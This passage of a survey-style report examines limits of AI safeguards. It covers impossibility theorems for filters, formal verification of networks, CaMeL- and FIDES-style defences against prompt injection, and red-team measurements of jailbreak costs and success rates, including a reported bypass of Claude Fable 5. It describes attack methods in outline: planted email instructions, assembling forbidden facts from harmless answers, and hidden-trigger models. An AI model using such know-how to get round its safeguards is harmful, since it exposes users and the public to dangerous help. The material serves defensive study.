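| Prompts | A secret key shared with the model | All efficient ones | One-way functions |
| Answers | No key | All efficient ones | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that is hard to compute |

### Some models or every model

The theorem about prompts has this form:

For every M, there is an M′ such that every fast filter fails on M′.

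M′ is a new model built for the proof, so the theorem does not show that attackers can jailbreak an arbitrary deployed model. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) warn against the much stronger reading that every fast filter fails on every deployed model. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) suggests that stronger reading.

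Even the weaker claim implies that, if time-lock puzzles exist, no company can truthfully guarantee that its fast filter will block harmful prompts no matter which model the customer uses. A sound guarantee has to assume something about the model, such as that it has no hidden behaviour, and checking that assumption may require access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues therefore argue that government auditors should have access to the weights.

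### Whether the premises fit real systems

One objection is that nobody would build a model like M′. In 2025, Ball and colleagues conceded that the models in their proofs behave in a "contrived and deliberately pathological manner", but replied that in cryptography, weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. The warning is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that any particular theorem matters in practice, because people rarely cite the contrived flaws that never led to attacks.

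In the 2026 version's experiments, two small filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts. These look like ordinary classification errors, which can occur without any computational barrier. A follow-up study by other researchers is more relevant because its attacks exploited the gap in computing power and got past the safeguards of several commercial chat services. However, its lead author, Jaiden Fairoze, told Quanta Magazine that the team "didn't really use any actual cryptography", so the theorem does not imply that a somewhat stronger filter would have missed those attacks.

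The objection is weaker when the operator does not trust the source of the model, because a malicious supplier, or someone who tampered with the training data, would have a reason to create hidden behaviour. For an honestly trained model, the theorem shows what a filter's guarantee cannot cover, but it is not evidence that the model has a hidden weakness.

An operator could also use a filter as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald give two reasons for setting this case aside: the operator could use the filter in place of the model, and the filter would need aligning too. These reasons cast doubt on whether such a filter is worthwhile, but they do not prove that it would fail, and Marinov and Fitzgerald acknowledge that the theorem does not rule out one that works. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability. This goes further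 than their proof, which shows that much weaker filters fail for some models, but not that every model needs an equally strong filter or that equal resources would be enough.

The theorem assumes that a filter has no access to the model's internals, so it does not cover probes, which read the model's internal states. Because a probe draws on the model's own computation, it might detect a disguised request that a separate filter using the same amount of compute would miss, but the theorem does not show that probes work. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a cryptographic argument that some hidden triggers are impossible to predict. The argument treats the trigger as a black box, and its extension to methods that can see inside the model remains a conjecture in the paper.

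Other harms are easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a program that blocks any answer containing one of a set of secret strings. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks on it, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. The check works because the set of forbidden strings is finite and known, though it could miss a secret the model expresses in another form. Overdoses in the pharmacy's written advice are harder for software to spot, but a pharmacist can usually recognise one in seconds. A classifier's mistakes on such advice probably come from imperfect training, which the theorem does not address. The premise that harm is hard to compute is more plausible for advice whose effects take months to appear.

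Other work from 2026 adds less than it may seem to. *The Defense Trilemma* proves that a program that rewrites prompts cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. The proof does not cover output filters, yes-or-no classifiers, or systems that may refuse, which excludes most of the filters that operators use. Dutt and colleagues found that the rate of harmful outputs fell as filters did more work but levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by keywords, and their tests had limited budgets, so the results cannot show what a larger budget would achieve.

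### Rice's theorem and filters with unlimited time

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, pointed out that language models write programs, so a filter may have to judge what a program will do. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure, however long it runs, can do this correctly for every program. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

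Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes small programs that print patients' doses, and a checker must decide whether a program will ever print a dose above 40 mg. For any program A, we can write a new program that runs A without printing anything and then, if A finishes, prints "80". The new program breaks the limit exactly when A finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, because a program could run the procedure on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the proof of Rice's theorem for properties in general.

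Running a program long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes, but in general no amount of running can show that it will never take one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when the paper appeared.

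Rice's theorem allows a checker whose approvals are always correct, as long as it may also refuse safe programs. The pharmacy's checker could approve only programs that have no loops and print only 10, 20 or 40. Every approved program would obey the limit, but the checker would refuse a safe program that loops through the days of the week and prints 20 for each. More rules would let it approve more programs, but never all the safe ones. For any set of rules n bits long that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about n bits that the rules do not approve.

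This may not matter to the pharmacy because, as Pérez-Acle points out, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. A few program templates might be enough. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe, which *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) stresses in reply to a common misreading.

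Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. If programs may run for only an hour, a checker can test each one by running it for an hour. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for about the full time limit on some programs. Without a time limit, a program with 300 bits of memory can pass through 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) states before it repeats itself, and checking some programs of about that size would take roughly that many steps. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are rare, so they matter mainly when an attacker writes or commissions the program.

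Glukhov and colleagues have another theorem that covers ordinary sentences such as "Take 80 mg a day", which Rice's theorem does not make hard to judge. They count a text as harmful if its reader knows how to convert it back into a harmful one. A filter that has no information about which conversions the reader knows must allow everything or nothing, because any harmless text might stand for a harmful one.

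This definition of harm is very broad. If a code used "The pharmacy closes at six" to stand for an overdose recommendation, the code itself would contain the recommendation. The theorem is more convincing for a general-purpose code that the reader and the model can agree on without knowing the answer in advance. Glukhov and colleagues discuss one way around the theorem, which is to allow only pre-approved outputs, but this would make the model less useful in the same way that the 300 approved answers limit the pharmacist.

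### Harm assembled from harmless answers

Even a filter that judges every answer correctly can fail to prevent harm. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant must not reveal which medicine a certain patient takes, and an attacker knows that it is one of four. If the assistant says in one conversation that the medicine needs refrigeration and in another that the patient takes it at night, the two facts together may identify the medicine, even though neither answer names it.

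Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish between attackers who want a model to produce a forbidden text and attackers who want to work out a forbidden fact. Resistance to jailbreaks does not stop someone who can work out the fact from permitted answers. To measure this risk, they compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the conversation:

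leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

With logarithms to base 2, if the attacker's confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.03 bits because the attacker is still almost certainly wrong.

Glukhov and colleagues tested two automated attackers on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. One attacker combined answers to harmless-looking questions, and the other used a jailbreak. The attacker that combined answers extracted more information in all four comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant in only three, and it triggered the filters less often.

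They also derive a guarantee. If a control limits the expected leakage from any single answer to ε, then k answers leak at most

kε + a term for the dependence between answers.

The extra term is zero under some conditions, for example if the model's answers are deterministic. To keep each answer within the limit, the software can randomly replace answers with an empty reply. It gives the real answer with probability

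t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any single answer),

or always, if this ratio is above 1.

The mechanism can withhold almost all real answers. Suppose the worst single answer leaks 2 bits, the extra term is zero, and the pharmacy wants to limit the total leakage over 100 questions to 0.1 bits. Then ε is 0.001 and t is 0.0005, so only one question in 2,000 gets a real answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that usefulness falls by the same factor for every question the mechanism covers.

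A more selective control could do better, but they also prove a limit for every control that keeps leakage below ε. A legitimate user can learn a lot only if their question differs from the forbidden ones, or if the answer would make an attacker more confident of something permissible. This limit therefore mainly affects people who need the same facts as attackers, such as a nurse who asks what dose of a medicine is toxic.

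To apply the guarantee, an operator also needs a list of forbidden questions, assumptions about what attackers already believe, and a value for k. The operator can count the questions from one account, but not those the same person asks from other accounts or asks another company's model.

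## Formal verification of the model and of the software around it

The impossibility theorems rule out filters that work for every model or every program, but not proofs about one particular system. Operators can attempt such proofs through formal verification, either of the network itself or of the ordinary software around it. So far, formal verification has been much more successful with the software.

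### How a verifier proves a property of a network

A verification problem consists of a region of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in that region. Many of the networks that researchers verify are built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

Suppose the pharmacy has a tiny network that measures how far a new dose is from the patient's usual one. The input x is the difference in milligrams, and the output is

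y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The pharmacy wants to prove that y never exceeds 15 when x is between −10 and 10. The quickest method, bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 10, so y is between 0 and 20. This does not prove the limit of 15, because the calculation allows both ReLUs to reach 10 at once, which no single x can cause. The verifier therefore splits the region:

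- If x is between 0 and 10, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 10.
- If x is between −10 and 0, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 10.

The property therefore holds for all infinitely many values of x. If the pharmacy had asked for a limit of 9, the verifier would have found a counterexample, such as x = 9.5.

Within each case the network is a linear formula, which a constraint solver can handle exactly, but there can be as many as 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle, with one input for each true-or-false variable and an output that reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the puzzle. Checking whether the output can reach 1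 is then the same as checking whether the puzzle has a solution.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' method splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. They applied it to 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has only five inputs but 300 ReLUs, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

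### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. The table shows its results on four sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Result |
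|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice over a range of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same label for all points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 proved, 662 refuted, of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 proved, of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to some or all pixels | 18 proved, of 18 |

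Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the steering experiments, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG16 and nearly a million times as many as the vision transformers. The vision transformers are the better comparison because language models are also transformers. VGG16 is probably manageable because, when the permitted change to the input is small, most of its ReLUs cannot switch between zero and a positive value, so there are few cases to check separately. Treating the zero and positive cases of each ReLU separately does not make a transformer's formula linear, because its attention layers multiply values that all depend on the input.

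The team that set the transformer problems had left out images that were easy to prove or refute, so verification would succeed on a larger share of ordinary images than 123 of 200. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so ACT's result still needs confirmation. Ladner and colleagues list a long-term goal of producing proofs that others can check.

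The safeNLP problems come closest to a filter for a chat service. One of the two classifiers handles questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other handles medical queries. The designers rewrote each sentence several ways without changing its meaning, and a separate language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier had to show that the classifier gives the same label to every point in the smallest box containing all the versions. A counterexample in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof covers only wordings that the separate model places inside the box, so an attacker's paraphrase may fall outside it.

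*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to verify GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the next-token prediction stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change very slightly, by about 0.002 in one test. Replacing one token with another probably changes these numbers much more, so the range checked may contain only one prompt that an attacker could send. The method also relies on a safety multiplier that the researchers chose by testing, so its results are good evidence rather than strict proof. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the wrong certificates in 450 checks but reduced the main verification rate from 54% to 40%.

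Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers model a network with exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs it rounds at every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) finds that existing techniques cannot certify that a network's code is free of faults. Its test problems account for rounding and include networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

### Proofs based on how a network works

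In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs about a network's performance by first working out what the network does. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, calculated from the dimensions in the paper. They found that the networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to.

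The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. A shorter proof separates the network into three paths and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. It needs about 4 million times less computation and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. An even shorter proof, which uses more of the explanation, lowers the guaranteed accuracy to about 70%.

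The bounds become weaker because the explanation leaves out parts of the network that look like noise. A proof has to allow for the most harm this noise could do, and these worst cases add up across the network even if the actual noise is small. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle, and it would probably be worse in a network with many layers.

These proofs cover the whole input space, unlike most of the competition's proofs, but they concern average accuracy. A model with a proven accuracy of at least 95.3% could still give nearly 790,000 wrong answers, and an attacker needs only one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge explanations by how tight a bound and how short a proof they allow. That may be more useful than the guarantees.

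### Scale and specification

A verifier that could handle any language model would still need a formula for "harmless advice", and there is no agreed formula. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately uses the word "properties" instead of "specifications" for what verifiers prove. For images, a usable property is that the label stays the same after a small change, but this falls well short of specifying that the network recognises what is in the picture.

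The pharmacy could define harmful text as whatever a trained classifier flags, but the proof would then be only as accurate as the classifier, just as InferenceGuard's guarantee is only as accurate as its cost model. The dose field avoids both problems because its specification is one line long and a decoding constraint enforces it regardless of model size.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI and its critics

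*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a world model, a specification and a verifier. It bases its case on an analogy with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. It argues that if AI systems become at least as critical, their developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their safety. The talk *Provably Safe AI* goes further, using an analogy with medicines to propose making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds.

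The talk also describes a way around the problem of scale. An automated method analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and produced Python code for the algorithm it found. A proof in the verification language Dafny then showed that this code adds any numbers correctly. Anyone who needs the guarantee can run the code instead of the network. But addition has an exact definition and a short algorithm, which tasks like giving medical advice lack.

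Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. According to the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry. The speaker mentions that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. A supporter can reply that a system with a narrow job needs only a narrow world model, such as the pharmacy's table of tablet strengths and maximum doses. This reply works for the dose field, but it does not show that the patient will be safe, because the right maximum may depend on a kidney problem missing from the records, and no proof can detect missing data.

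Critics also object that engineers have known about formal methods for decades and still rarely verify whole systems. Supporters can answer that proofs used to require much expert work, which AI can increasingly do. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software tools but argues that they cannot replace work on AI safety, because developers who built only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers it plausible that guaranteed systems could remain competitive. For general-purpose language models, the critics currently have the better case, because nobody has supplied the specification or verified a network of that size.

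AI systems became much better at writing machine-checked proofs in 2026. A small trusted program checks every step of these proofs, so it does not matter whether a person or a model wrote them. AI has also made verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, to write a verifier called vibecheck in two months. It came second in the competition, settling 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner.

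This progress could ease the problem of scale. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for their small networks, and AI could search through many more explanations and strategies. However, if the noise in a network has no structure, a short proof may not exist. So far, vibecheck has matched the best existing tools but has not handled much larger networks.

Better proofs do little to help specify harmlessness. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem expresses what the pharmacy wants. Proof and specification are both much easier for the software around the model, where the code can be short and the rules concern actions.

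### Separating the plan from untrusted text

An assistant sends emails or places orders through tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs when the model calls them. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a design intended to protect such assistants against prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

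Suppose a customer writes "Read the email from my doctor and order the medicine it mentions." A third party may have planted instructions in the email. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the customer's request, but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the name of the medicine and orders it to the address on file.
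2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a second, "quarantined" model reads it. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case the name of a medicine.
4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the operator checks the call and its labels, and allows or denies it.

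Planted text cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives that text. It can still change the name of the medicine. The operator could require this name to come from a trusted source, but that would also block the legitimate order. A policy that compares the name with the patient's prescription record would let the legitimate order through.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. FIDES labels anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted, and it labels a summary of two documents as readable only by people who may read both. If the patient and the pharmacist may read one document, and the pharmacist and the doctor may read the other, only the pharmacist may read the summary.

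In FIDES, the planning model chooses each step after seeing the results of earlier ones. This matters for requests such as "do the tasks on today's list", which can't be planned without knowing what is on the list. To keep untrusted text from influencing the model's choices, the software stores it in variables that the model can pass to tools without reading. If the model needs information from that text, a quarantined model answers in a fixed format enforced by constrained decoding.

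### What the policy checks guarantee

In both designs, the software carries out a consequential tool call only if the policy allows it, so no forbidden call can take place, whatever the models write. As with constrained decoding, the proof does not depend on how well a model resists attacks.

The proof assumes that every action passes through the check, that the labels are correct and that the software has no relevant bugs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features, such as exceptions, that make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

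Labels track only the data that the software copies or processes, so an observer may still be able to infer information that they don't track. Costa and colleagues call the secrecy that such tracking can enforce "explicit secrecy". If the pharmacy's assistant orders a refrigerated van only for patients who take a certain medicine, the delivery company can guess the medicine, even though the order doesn't name it.

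Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. FIDES stopped every attack when it enforced suitable policies, but without policy checks some attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. The policies therefore provide the protection. Separating out the untrusted text mainly helps the assistant complete tasks under those policies. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic assistant when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The extra machinery reduced usefulness by 6.3% when the checks were off.

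Because the guarantee comes from the design, the perfect score against attacks mainly shows that the implementation and the policies work as intended.

These designs can greatly reduce a model's usefulness. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the other 48, the plan did not achieve what the user wanted, and in at least 17, the policies blocked the plan. They did not run the model on its own, so these figures don't show how many of the failures CaMeL caused. They expect stronger planning models to produce fewer bad plans.

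### Checking a whole plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time. They are poorly suited to rules about the order of events, such as "no order goes out until the assistant has asked a pharmacist for approval". CaMeLoT checks such rules before the program runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through them. In its notation, the pharmacy's rule would be

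AG(call_send_order ⇒ request_approval_called)

AG means "in every state on every path". Verifying the formula proves that the program asks for approval before sending the order, but a separate check has to confirm, while the program runs, that the pharmacist agrees. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that breaks it, which the planning model can use to repair the plan.

This kind of verification is feasible because the plans are short and the language excludes arbitrary loops. CaMeLoT assumes that each remaining loop could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. Rice's theorem makes this unavoidable for a verifier that never approves an unsafe program.

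Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an assistant in a security operations centre, and an unsafe plan that breaks each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected, because the team had chosen rules that go beyond CaMeL's checks on single calls. CaMeLoT does not replace those checks, because it could fully reproduce only 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies. Most of the others depend on facts that become known only when the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

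CaMeLoT also addresses a small part of the specification problem. A language model can turn a user's request into rules, but only of certain fixed types, such as "b may happen only after a". Ordinary software rejects any rule that refers to an unknown tool and translates the rest into formulas. This works because actions have names and an order, but there is no equivalent list of parts for defining "harmless advice".

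### What these designs leave unprotected

The guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES cover actions and data flow, not whether a text is true or harmless. Suppose a tampered web page gives 80 mg as the maximum dose of a medicine whose real maximum is 40 mg. The quarantined model may extract the wrong figure, and the interpreter will correctly label it as coming from an untrusted page. A policy can keep the figure out of the order form, but if the assistant is allowed to show customers information from the web, it can repeat the figure in its advice without breaking any rule. Showing the source next to the figure would at least give the customer a reason to check it.

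Both designs also treat the user as trusted, because they aim to protect users from third parties. A customer who tries to jailbreak the pharmacy's assistant is outside that threat model. That customer can ask for any plan and supply values that the software labels as trusted. To prevent this, the pharmacy would have to label the customer's text as untrusted wherever it affects a dose, and take the permitted dose from its own records. The policy checks would then limit what a hostile customer could order, but the customer could still persuade the model to write dangerous advice.

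## Attack tests of deployed systems: what they establish about cost and risk

Operators rely on red-teaming because no proof guarantees that a general-purpose model will give a hostile customer only safe advice. Testers attack the whole system that customers use, including the model, its system prompt, its classifiers and any rules for closing accounts.

If testers break the pharmacy's assistant in six hours, the fastest attack takes at most six hours for people with their skills and tools. If they give up after 200 hours, the pharmacy learns only that those testers needed more time, and someone else may find an attack in an afternoon.

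### The price of a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The team, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ran the tests in July 2026 and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. The team tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer, and ran the full set of requests only for combinations that did well on smaller samples.

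| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are averages per jailbreak found. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

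The $14,200 figure is a different kind of estimate, because nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be measured. It comes from the rule of three. After 1,000 random combinations without a success, for example, the share that would succeed is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker who draws from the same pool needs at least 333 tries on average. The result is a lower bound on the average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker will have to spend. If 0.3% of the combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 tries.

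The bound also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. Ten times as many failed combinations would have raised it about tenfold without any change to the models. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 bound in biology, where no combination was universal for either, so it can't show which of the four models is best defended there.

Errors in judging the answers probably make the counts too low. On 600 human-labeled answers, the automated judges missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If the misses are spread evenly, an attack that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal.

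The most important omission was adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues left them out deliberately. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences they tested. FAR.AI accordingly warns in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". The results for Grok and Gemini are much firmer, since a better attacker could only have found more weaknesses.

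### Success per attempt and hours of expert work

Other testers measure how often a single attempt works. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these rates for attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons from three models it reported on in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

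If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts at a 1.4% success rate, or about 11 attempts at 6.2%. A single success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates do not contradict FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

Real attempts are far from independent. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance, hardly anyone would fail 200 times in a row. Most of the other 3,329 people must have made few attempts or had much lower chances than the successful ones. For an operator who wants to know what a skilled attacker can do, the most successful participants are a better guide than the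 average.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to jailbreak AI systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one system to answer requests about biological misuse. Getting such answers from another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours.

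This is progress, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimate uses only one search per system. If a working attack is equally likely to turn up in any hour of searching, a single 7-hour search is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average time to find an attack of about 2 to 280 hours.

The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). It attributes the improvement mostly to companies' work on safeguards, which has focused mainly on a few dangerous subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the summary of a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives attack times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A pharmacy should therefore do its own tests of how well a model resists requests for dangerous dosing advice,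 even if the model has excellent protection against weapons requests.

Results can also depend heavily on whether a test uses attacks in one message or attacks spread over a conversation, so neither kind of test can replace the other. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared the two. In the conversation tests, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it fell by about 35 percentage points for Nova Lite.

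Test results also go out of date because companies adjust safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses over time to a fixed set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. An operator that uses a model through an online service may not notice such a change unless it repeats its own tests.

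### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a single reported bypass took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Anthropic had released the model on June 9 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, at the same time, but only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

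On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that the government acted because of national security concerns about the models' cybersecurity abilities. These accounts are compatible, because the bypass may have given attackers nothing new while still proving that the safeguards could fail. A government that sees one such failure cannot easily tell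 how far the problem extends.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it does not measure how often the classifier misses attacks in general. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead, so a false alarm does less harm than a refusal would.

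### Safety margins and a scale for severity

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The pharmacy could do the same by blocking any advice above 30 mg a day, although the real limit is 40 mg. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier might then obtain advice to take 35 mg, which is safe. But the assistant could no longer recommend 40 mg to patients who need it.

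Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. It has since narrowed the biology classifier, which now blocks many fewer harmless requests than at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Any ranking of safeguards has to account for blocked harmless requests, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its answer rate on harmless ones.

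A margin helps most against attacks that shift the classifier's boundary a little. It does not bound what an attacker can get, because a classifier can score plainly harmful text as safe. If the pharmacy's classifier fails to recognise a dose stated as a number of tablets, it will still miss that dose after its limit is lowered from 40 mg to 30 mg.

Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. This is a judgement from experience, since the known impossibility theorems do not settle the matter for a particular model, but the UK institute's record of breaking every system it tested supports it. If some jailbreaks are inevitable, companies and governments need a way to decide which ones are urgent. With partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational)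 to CJS-4 (critical). It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many different offensive tasks does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. In one of the draft's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but today it is rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

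Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it is troubling when those tools include other companies' models. If one company's model can be jailbroken into giving dangerous help, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a second company's model rates as less severe. Each company could then truthfully rate its own jailbreaks as minor because attackers can get the same help from the other's model.

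### How much several layers add

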